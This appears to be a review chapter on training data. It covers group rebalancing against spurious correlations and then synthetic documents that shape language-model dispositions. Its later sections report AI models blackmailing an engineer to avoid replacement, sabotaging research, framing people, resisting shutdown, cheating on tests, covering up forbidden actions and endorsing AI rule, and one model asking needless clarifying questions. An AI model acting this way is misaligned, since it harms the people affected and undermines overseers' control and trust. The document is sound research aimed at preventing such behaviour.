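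Subsampling discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, less than 5% of the data. Reweighting keeps every picture and either multiplies its loss by the weight in the table or draws the rare groups more often. These two options have the same effect on average. Both subsampling and reweighting need a background label for every training picture.

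Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling did slightly better than reweighting, despite discarding so much data. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for reweighting. Averaged over four image and text datasets, the two were almost level, at 78.8% and 78.4%, but a pass through the subsampled data took 5 minutes instead of 33.

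Reweighting can lose its effect because large networks can memorise rare examples. Once a network fits all 56 waterbirds on land, their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 21.4 makes little difference. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network classified every training picture correctly, but only 60% of the test pictures in its worst group. Reweighting therefore works best with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with neither, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 for subsampling.

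Balancing only the labels doesn't require knowing each image's background, but it leaves 95% of the waterbirds on water. In the same tests, reweighting by label gave 86.1% on Waterbirds and subsampling by label gave 82.4%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. Subsampling cuts the number of landbirds to match the number of waterbirds. This keeps only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water, so the model loses many of its counterexamples.

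### Training for the worst group

Reweighting gives every group equal influence even if some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise maxᵍ Lᵍ, where Lᵍ is the average loss on group g

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After a batch from group g, it multiplies that group's weight by e^(η·Lᵍ), where Lᵍ is the group's loss and η is a small step size, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.5 and 0.1. If η = 0.1, the group with the higher loss has e^(0.1 × 1.4 × 20) ≈ 16 times the weight of the other after 20 updates for each group.

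A low training loss on a small group may still hide a high test loss, so the researchers also added C/√(group size) to each group's loss. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps working on the small group for longer. They then compared three methods on Waterbirds, tuning each one:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
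|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Group DRO needs the same labels as reweighting, and here it gained 3.4 points on the worst group but lost 1.6 points in average accuracy. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Reweighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

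Whether rebalancing lowers average accuracy depends on how the average is calculated. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training data, so pictures whose background matches the bird make up 95% of the average. In Kumar's results, reweighting raised overall accuracy from 85.8% to 92.3% on the Waterbirds test pictures, which split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. If his group results are weighted by the training shares instead, average accuracy falls from 97.0% to 95.3%. Rebalancing therefore lowers average accuracy if the correlation holds where the model is used, but may raise it if the correlation breaks down.

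Like reweighting, group DRO can't make up for a group with no pictures in the training data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 82.2% when the training data included the two rare groups and 27.6% when it didn't. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes an extra pretraining stage that makes image-and-text models less sensitive to backgrounds. With this stage, worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when the Waterbirds training data contained no exceptions to the correlation.

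### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer on balanced data takes less computation than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its last layer, and refit that layer on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. Only the small dataset needs group labels.

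Rebalancing can work because an ordinary network may have learned to recognise both the birds and the backgrounds, but give the backgrounds too much weight in its final decision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Let Samples Speak*. They kept a network's internal features unchanged and refitted only the final classifier, sampling evenly from groups that their method had inferred. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.9%, so the features must already have contained much of the information needed.

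### Inferring the groups from a model's errors

If nobody has labelled the backgrounds, a first model's mistakes may reveal the exceptions. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model briefly, so that it learns mainly the easy cue, and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model with those examples repeated many times. On average over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than with ordinary training, which closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy was 4.2 points lower.

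Kumar looks for the exceptions after training, when the model may have memorised them and stopped getting them wrong. He blurs each training picture and checks whether the model's answer changes, expecting memorised answers to change more easily. On Waterbirds, this flagged 462 pictures. Only 169 of them belonged to the two rare groups, but that was 70% of all the pictures in those groups. Rebalancing with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The method is promising but not yet reliable, because he tested it on one dataset with one random seed.

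Methods that infer groups for training often still need some group labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues choose settings, such as how long to train the first model, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points for all seven methods they tested.

Waterbirds makes tuning easier than usual because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in its validation set. A validation set a quarter the size of the training set, with the same skew, would contain only 14 waterbirds on land, so one picture would change the measured accuracy on that group by 7 points.

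### Reading the comparison tables

Li and colleagues compared many of these methods in December 2025. These are some of their Waterbirds results, with the labels each method needs:

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 97.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | None | 91.1% | 95.7% |
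| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 18.8 points here and lowers average accuracy by 3.8 points. Average accuracy can fall much further on other datasets. On a collection of chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 74.5% but reduced average accuracy from 89.8% to 78.9%.

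Li and colleagues' method infers a picture's group from whether its features are closer to the centre of its own class or of another class. It does well without group labels, but it learns its correction from the validation pictures, which are already balanced in Waterbirds, so it might do worse with a skewed validation set. Their original table lists Just Train Twice as needing no group labels, whereas *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) places it among the methods that need them for validation, which matches Liu and colleagues' description.

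The rows don't all seem to come from one matched experiment either. The group DRO figures are identical to those from 2019, but ordinary training scored 63.7% then, not the 72.6% in the table. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training more thoroughly and got 85.5%, only 1.6 points below their own group DRO result. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for ordinary training across its settings. A large gain in such a table may therefore show only that the ordinary model was badly tuned for the worst group.

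### When a group's share matters

Some imbalances make little difference. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 11 equal-sized versions of each dataset, varying a given group's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned without older patients was as accurate on them as one fine-tuned only on older patients. But on skin images from several collections, a model was almost 10% less accurate on one collection when it was left out of fine-tuning.

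Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data: how rare a group was in pretraining, how badly the model did on it beforehand, and how unevenly its labels were distributed. The researchers propose that a group's share matters when the pretrained model represents that group differently from the others. To measure this, they take examples with the same label and compute the total variation distance between two groups' distributions of the model's internal activity. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

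They prove a limit on how much shares can matter. Suppose two models differ only in their last layers, which training fitted to datasets with different group shares. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group

difference in accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies one point apart, accuracy on a group can differ by at most 5 points. Intuitively, a classifier can't treat two groups very differently if it can barely distinguish them. The theorem doesn't imply that shares must matter when the distance is large, but in the experiments, groups further apart were generally more sensitive to their shares.

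Alloula and colleagues then used the distances to make predictions for two large radiology models. The groups furthest apart differed in how the X-ray was taken, such as the view or procedure, while groups that differed in sex or ethnicity were closer together. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised group accuracy by two to three points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer with a limited budget could use the same calculation to decide which attributes to balance first, though the estimates are unreliable for very small groups.

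These experiments mainly concern how common a group is, rather than how strongly it correlates with a label. A small distance therefore suggests that a group's share doesn't need to change, but it doesn't show that a correlation like the one in Waterbirds is safe to ignore.

### Selecting a smaller training set

Developers also change correlations without intending to when they train on a subset of the data to save computing power. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the strength of a correlation by its bias level:

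bias level = the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a) over all cues a and labels y

If the two kinds of bird were equally common, water would appear behind 95% of the waterbirds and 50% of all the birds, giving a bias level of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Without a correlation, the level would be 1.

Many selection methods score examples by how hard they are for a model and keep the hardest. Examples that don't fit a shortcut tend to be hard, so keeping them usually weakens the correlation, while keeping the easiest examples strengthens it. One test used a set of car pictures with misleading objects nearby and a measure of bias whose maximum is 2 when two labels are equally common. The bias level was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 1.54 in the hardest tenth and 2.0 in the easiest. Scores based on how typical a picture looks to a pretrained network had much less effect.

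A weaker correlation didn't always produce a better model. These are worst-group accuracies after training on 40% of the data:

| Examples kept | Waterbirds | Hair colour in celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% |

Hard examples can also be mislabelled or too unusual to teach the model much. This affects methods that infer groups from errors too, because they may repeat such examples many times. *Mind the Tail* (2026) shows that the choice of pictures matters even when group counts are identical. With the same number of Waterbirds pictures from each group, a subset of each group's hardest pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.2%, while a subset of the easiest gave 64.0%.

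Selecting a subset of the training data can still help remove a known correlation. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) recommend balancing known groups when choosing the subset, and illustrate this with coloured digits. They also warn that discarding data aggressively may amplify bias.

### Several correlations at once

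Balancing becomes much harder as the number of cues grows. With ten yes/no cues and two kinds of bird, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups. The Waterbirds dataset would average 2.3 pictures per group, and many groups would be empty, so neither subsampling nor reweighting could balance them all.

The car pictures used by Dharmasiri and colleagues show the difficulty on a smaller scale. When only the background was misleading, training on a group-balanced subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 44.8% for a random subset. With several misleading cues, the figures were 50.4% and 16.8%. Balancing helped a lot in both cases, but the model was still much less reliable with several cues. Zhiheng Li and colleagues, who created the pictures, compare the problem to whac-a-mole, because suppressing one shortcut strengthens another.

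Balancing a broad attribute can also leave a more specific one that still predicts the label. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo or broadleaf forests, and the water backgrounds are oceans or lakes. Suppose every waterbird appeared in a bamboo forest or on the ocean, and every landbird in a broadleaf forest or on a lake. The four combinations of bird type and land or water background could be equal in size, but the specific background would still predict the bird type perfectly. Reweighting those four groups could not remove this correlation.

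However, a related attribute can sometimes stand in for one that nobody has recorded. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where blondness is correlated with sex. Instead of sex labels, they gave group DRO labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four groups defined by sex and hair colour was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used sex itself and 37.8% with ordinary training.

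### Correlations worth keeping

Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against trying to balance everything. They argue that the work would never end, because stronger models keep finding smaller correlations. They also argue that a fully balanced dataset would lose useful common sense and world knowledge. If "awful" appeared equally often in positive and negative film reviews, a model trained only on those reviews could not learn from the word alone that it usually expresses dislike.

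If 85% of the birds shown on water are waterbirds when the model is deployed, as in the Waterbirds training data, the background is a useful cue for classifying ambiguous pictures, as the skew is in the cooking example.

One reply is that a developer doesn't have to remove every correlation. The developer chooses the groups that reweighting and group DRO act on, and can choose them to target only the correlations likely to fail in use. Another reply is that a model can keep useful knowledge from pretraining if only a later stage uses balanced data, as in last-layer retraining. Both replies are stronger against the worry about losing knowledge than against the worry about endless correlations, because someone still has to identify the harmful correlations.

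There is also evidence that balancing can do harm. When Dharmasiri and colleagues tested subsets containing 40% of the data, the group-balanced subset gave lower worst-group accuracy than a random one on three of the ten datasets. One was MultiNLI, where Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that subsampling and reweighting did much worse than group DRO. They suggest that balancing is too drastic there because only a small proportion of the sentence pairs contain negation words.

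In *CLIP the Bias*, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2024) adjusted the image-and-text data for CLIP models to correct both the proportions of social groups and the associations between those groups and other concepts. Fine-tuning on the balanced data was effective against skewed proportions but less effective against associations. Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying pictures but could make them worse at matching pictures with captions. Better data and model designs reduced this decline.

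## Adding or filtering documents to change a model's dispositions

Training text also affects a language model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many situations. The web contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction in which machines rebel to research papers about models that deceive their developers. A model trained on this text and then told "You are an AI assistant" may behave like the AIs in the text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment when the behaviour goes against what developers and users want, such as lying to them or resisting being shut down.

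A developer could filter out text about AI, add documents in which AIs behave well, or add explanations of why they should. Adding documents has produced some large effects, but several shrank or vanished in situations unlike those in the documents, or after further training.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first used ordinary data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that portrayed other non-human minds negatively. They replaced the removed text, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data, by repeating documents that remained. The other two models used the ordinary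 data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or the model's own. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind about AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

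| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the most direct evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes models do worse on this test. Adding more bad examples had little effect, perhaps because the web already contains so many. Each model was trained only once, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be chance, but the fall to 9% is probably too large for that.

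In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The good documents reduced misaligned choices almost as much on the textbook questions (34 percentage points) as on the matched questions (36), which is evidence against this. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and on the same subjects, so even the textbook questions weren't very different from the documents.

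Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with demonstrations of good answers followed by preference tuning. Both stages included some safety examples. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained on good conduct 9%. The model trained on bad conduct was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly.

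The good documents can still work when they are added late in training. After post-training, a model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of training before post-training did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

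### Why adding worked better than filtering

Filtering worked well against knowledge of hazardous biology. But using it to correct a skew towards bad AIs leaves a gap in what the model has learned about AI. A model that has read almost nothing about AI must still choose between the two actions when asked, and it has to base the choice on something else it has learned.

The added documents fill that gap. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why. Combining filtering with adding documents worked about as well as adding them alone. A developer can therefore leave the rest of the corpus as it is, which is much easier than finding every troubling story about AI. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

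### The same documents in a reasoning model

A larger test had less encouraging results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good-conduct documents from Tice and colleagues, another on the same amount of the bad-conduct documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training, with demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

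As expected, the copy trained on good conduct did best on the original two-choice questions and the copy trained on bad conduct did worst. The differences were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The ranking did not hold on more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on good conduct and the copy trained on bad conduct scored similarly. Of the other two, the good-conduct copy did better on one that tests whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the bad-conduct copy did better on one that measures concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the copy with no added documents on all seven tests. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

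OpenAI suggests, as a guess, that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. This would also fit the earlier result that the model trained on bad conduct improved so much after post-training. OpenAI also mentions that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests.

### Comparing the two designs

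| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Added documents | About 5.5 billion tokens, mixed into other text | About 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
| Later training | Chat demonstrations and preference tuning, with some safety examples | Reasoning demonstrations and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
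| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chats and agent tasks |

The experiments gave consistent results on the one kind of test they share, so OpenAI's result is not a failed replication. The main disagreement is whether the effect extends to other situations. Tice and colleagues could not test this because their models were too weak to work as agents.

The smaller number of tokens probably isn't the main reason OpenAI found a smaller effect. The earlier experiment's late-stage versions used only about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and still showed a large effect. But the o4-mini-sized model had probably seen far more ordinary text, so 340 million tokens may have changed it less.

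Reasoning training is a more likely cause. On the chat and agent tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. It may also have weakened the documents' effect on the two-choice questions. Separating the effect of the training from that of the tests would require giving models of the same size both kinds of post-training and running all the tests on each. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the documents reliably change how a model answers questions about AIs in dilemmas, but may not change what it does on other tasks.

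### Giving reasons as well as examples

In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude models, acting as email agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to wipe them and was having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the company (2026) looked for training data that would prevent this kind of behaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

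The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples in which a model faces a very similar dilemma and doesn't take the harmful action. They then made a second version of these examples by giving the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote its answers, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers tended to discuss why the harmful action would be wrong, instead of simply ignoring it. These reasons appeared in the visible answer because the model's private reasoning was switched off.

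The researchers also tried data in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude only has to give a thoughtful answer and takes no action itself.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good action only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
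| Similar dilemmas, with reasons, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the larger set's result with about 28 times fewer tokens. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in a test can therefore make the test less informative, because the score improves more than the behaviour does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

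The comparison doesn't prove that the reasons caused the improvement. To produce the advice data, Claude wrote an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. So the advice format alone was not enough, but the rewriting could have improved the answers in ways other than explaining the reasons. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that training on the reason for a behaviour also improved generalisation in toy models, which is some evidence that the reasons helped here.

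### When safety training leaves a gap

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training on other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They favour the last. Almost all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. They think that when the model had to read company email and decide what to do, it defaulted to behaviour it had learned in pretraining from stories about AIs.

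This is a version of self-fulfilling misalignment in which expectations from pretraining matter most where later training leaves a gap. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in the research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour to the Claude character more than to AIs in general.

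The researchers then tried to change the expectations directly. They wrote fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution's principles, without targeting blackmail or the other tests. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. In another set of models, training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers tested models' knowledge of the constitution, training on documents worked better than training on the same information as questions and answers.

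Researchers also added descriptions of tools to the chats used in safety training. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but misbehaviour in the agent tests fell faster than it did without the descriptions. The more varied training situations seem to have helped the model apply what it had learned about harmful requests more widely.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning wasn't the problem because the models got better during it, not worse. But the runs they describe in detail used situations designed to teach harmlessness, so those runs aren't evidence about training on mathematics, code or office work. They also don't conflict with OpenAI's results, which came from reasoning training with no safety content. The benefits of the documents may fade unless the reinforcement learning that follows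 supports them.

### Different values from the same fine-tuning

The same fine-tuning data can be consistent with several values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine which value a model learns. They wrote two specifications, or statements of how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a belief that things should be affordable and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese.

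The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four random seeds. Auditing only the shared data would have missed the cause, as in Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment.

Li and colleagues used the same method against misbehaviour in agent tests, where a model learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Their specification explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data were simple chats. These are the rates of misbehaviour for two open models with 32 billion weights:

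| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped most when fine-tuning data were scarce. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many chats to reach the same rate of misbehaviour. When Qwen3 was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 chats that included written reasoning, its misbehaviour rate was close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show whether they made a difference.

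The researchers also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They expanded a five-rule specification into two versions of equal length, one with reasons for each rule and the other with many subrules. Both versions reduced misbehaviour. Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing one fault, where a model twists its safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to zero with reasons and 2% with subrules. So a developer who can't foresee every case has some grounds for explaining the rules, though adding rules also helps.

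### When later data point the other way

In the cheese experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted either value. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when a few examples do. They invented a shipping office in which an AI assigns crews to voyages. The AI could either follow a charter for sharing the work fairly or always hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents describing AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter also meant hiring the cheapest crew.

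When following the charter and minimising cost later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the AI hired the cheapest crew against the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. In a model trained on documents about AIs that minimise cost, replacing 2% of the examples with ones favouring the charter reduced the choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

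The compression account of learning makes this less surprising. Hiring the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter rule fails on 164 of them. By the formula used for the misleading ground in the cow photographs, the charter rule therefore needs about 0.14 extra bits per example, or about 1,160 bits in total. The documents may have made the charter rule easier to learn, but apparently not by enough to offset this. The calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these code lengths in a model of this size.

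In ordinary chats, the versions trained with and without the 164 examples described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two rules without examples of an AI applying them. This matters because developers hope to use documents to teach behaviour they can't demonstrate.

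Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a model that could reason in writing, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When allowed to reason, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still hired the cheapest crew. These findings support the suggestion that reasoning training reduced the effect in OpenAI's experiment. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, and the shipping task is much simpler than real work.

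Later data can also weaken a disposition without contradicting it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on about 2,500 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on a similar number of questions and answers scored 40%. After both models had trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, this advantage had almost disappeared, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%. The initial comparison favoured the documents, because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

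Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found a more lasting effect than they did, and suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. They added documents to a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them earlier. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents about compassionate AIs worked better than documents about compassion that never mentioned AI. A model seems more likely to adopt a trait if the text attributes that trait to AIs.

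Almost every commercial model goes through a great deal of training after midtraining, and this can undo developers' changes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that harmless fine-tuning can erase a behaviour that developers had added while preserving the model's abilities. Adding documents also doesn't protect a model against every kind of harmful later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that about 200 million tokens presenting reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment.

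### Skews in the added data

Synthetic documents can introduce biases of their own. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. One was checking what users want, so the researchers generated chats in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each chat was reasonable, but the data contained too few requests that the model should simply answer. As a result, it learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

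The researchers now have a language model search batches of the data for recurring patterns, then count how common each one is in a larger sample. This detects skews that no one would notice by reading examples one at a time. Removing chats that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings in the trained model's answers from 26% to 20%. Removing them didn't change how often the model went along with a user's delusions, although the researchers had suspected the two were connected.

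In these experiments, fine-tuning on chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data in format or subject. Midtraining on documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. But the team needed weeks to get any positive results from midtraining, and early versions badly damaged the model's other abilities. Some of those versions could list the intended traits but didn't show them in conversation, so a developer can't assume that a good score on knowledge of the traits means the training has worked. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that models which knew more about the constitution also tended to behave better.

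Another objection, discussed in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, is that a more capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. One reply is that developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The reply also cites earlier evidence that the stated reliability of a document's source makes little difference to what a model learns from it. That evidence comes from existing models, so it may not hold for more capable ones.

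### Rewarding good traits directly

Developers can also try to change dispositions through reinforcement learning, without adding documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small number of realistic conversations into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. Each conversation tested a trait such as honesty, openness to correction or concern for people's welfare in a situation where the trait was difficult to show. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations.

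Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. When the training conversations were only about health, the model also became less likely to deceive or to cheat on tasks. When they excluded health and science, its answers to health questions still improved. The effect was broader than the one OpenAI found with documents three months earlier. But the two experiments used different models and training, so they don't show that rewards work better than documents in general.

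The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but it still responded to prompts asking for better health advice. It held up better when the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice too, but they compared it there with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection.

A later judgement from Anthropic was less favourable than these results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This claim allows for exceptions, and Kutasov and colleagues had already found that training on test-like dilemmas carried over badly. But they had also reported that better data and explanations carried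 over well, and that Anthropic had used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey was writing after Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and at least some of those models had probably received the improved training.

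## Anticipating effects that spread beyond the training examples

Developers can also change a model's dispositions unintentionally, when fine-tuning on one narrow task alters its behaviour on others. The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also endorsed AI ruling over people and expressed extremist and misogynistic views in conversations unrelated to code.

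On eight open-ended questions, the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem. In another control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. That model also showed hardly any broad misbehaviour. The effect therefore depended on the request as well as the code, and an audit of the code alone would have missed it.

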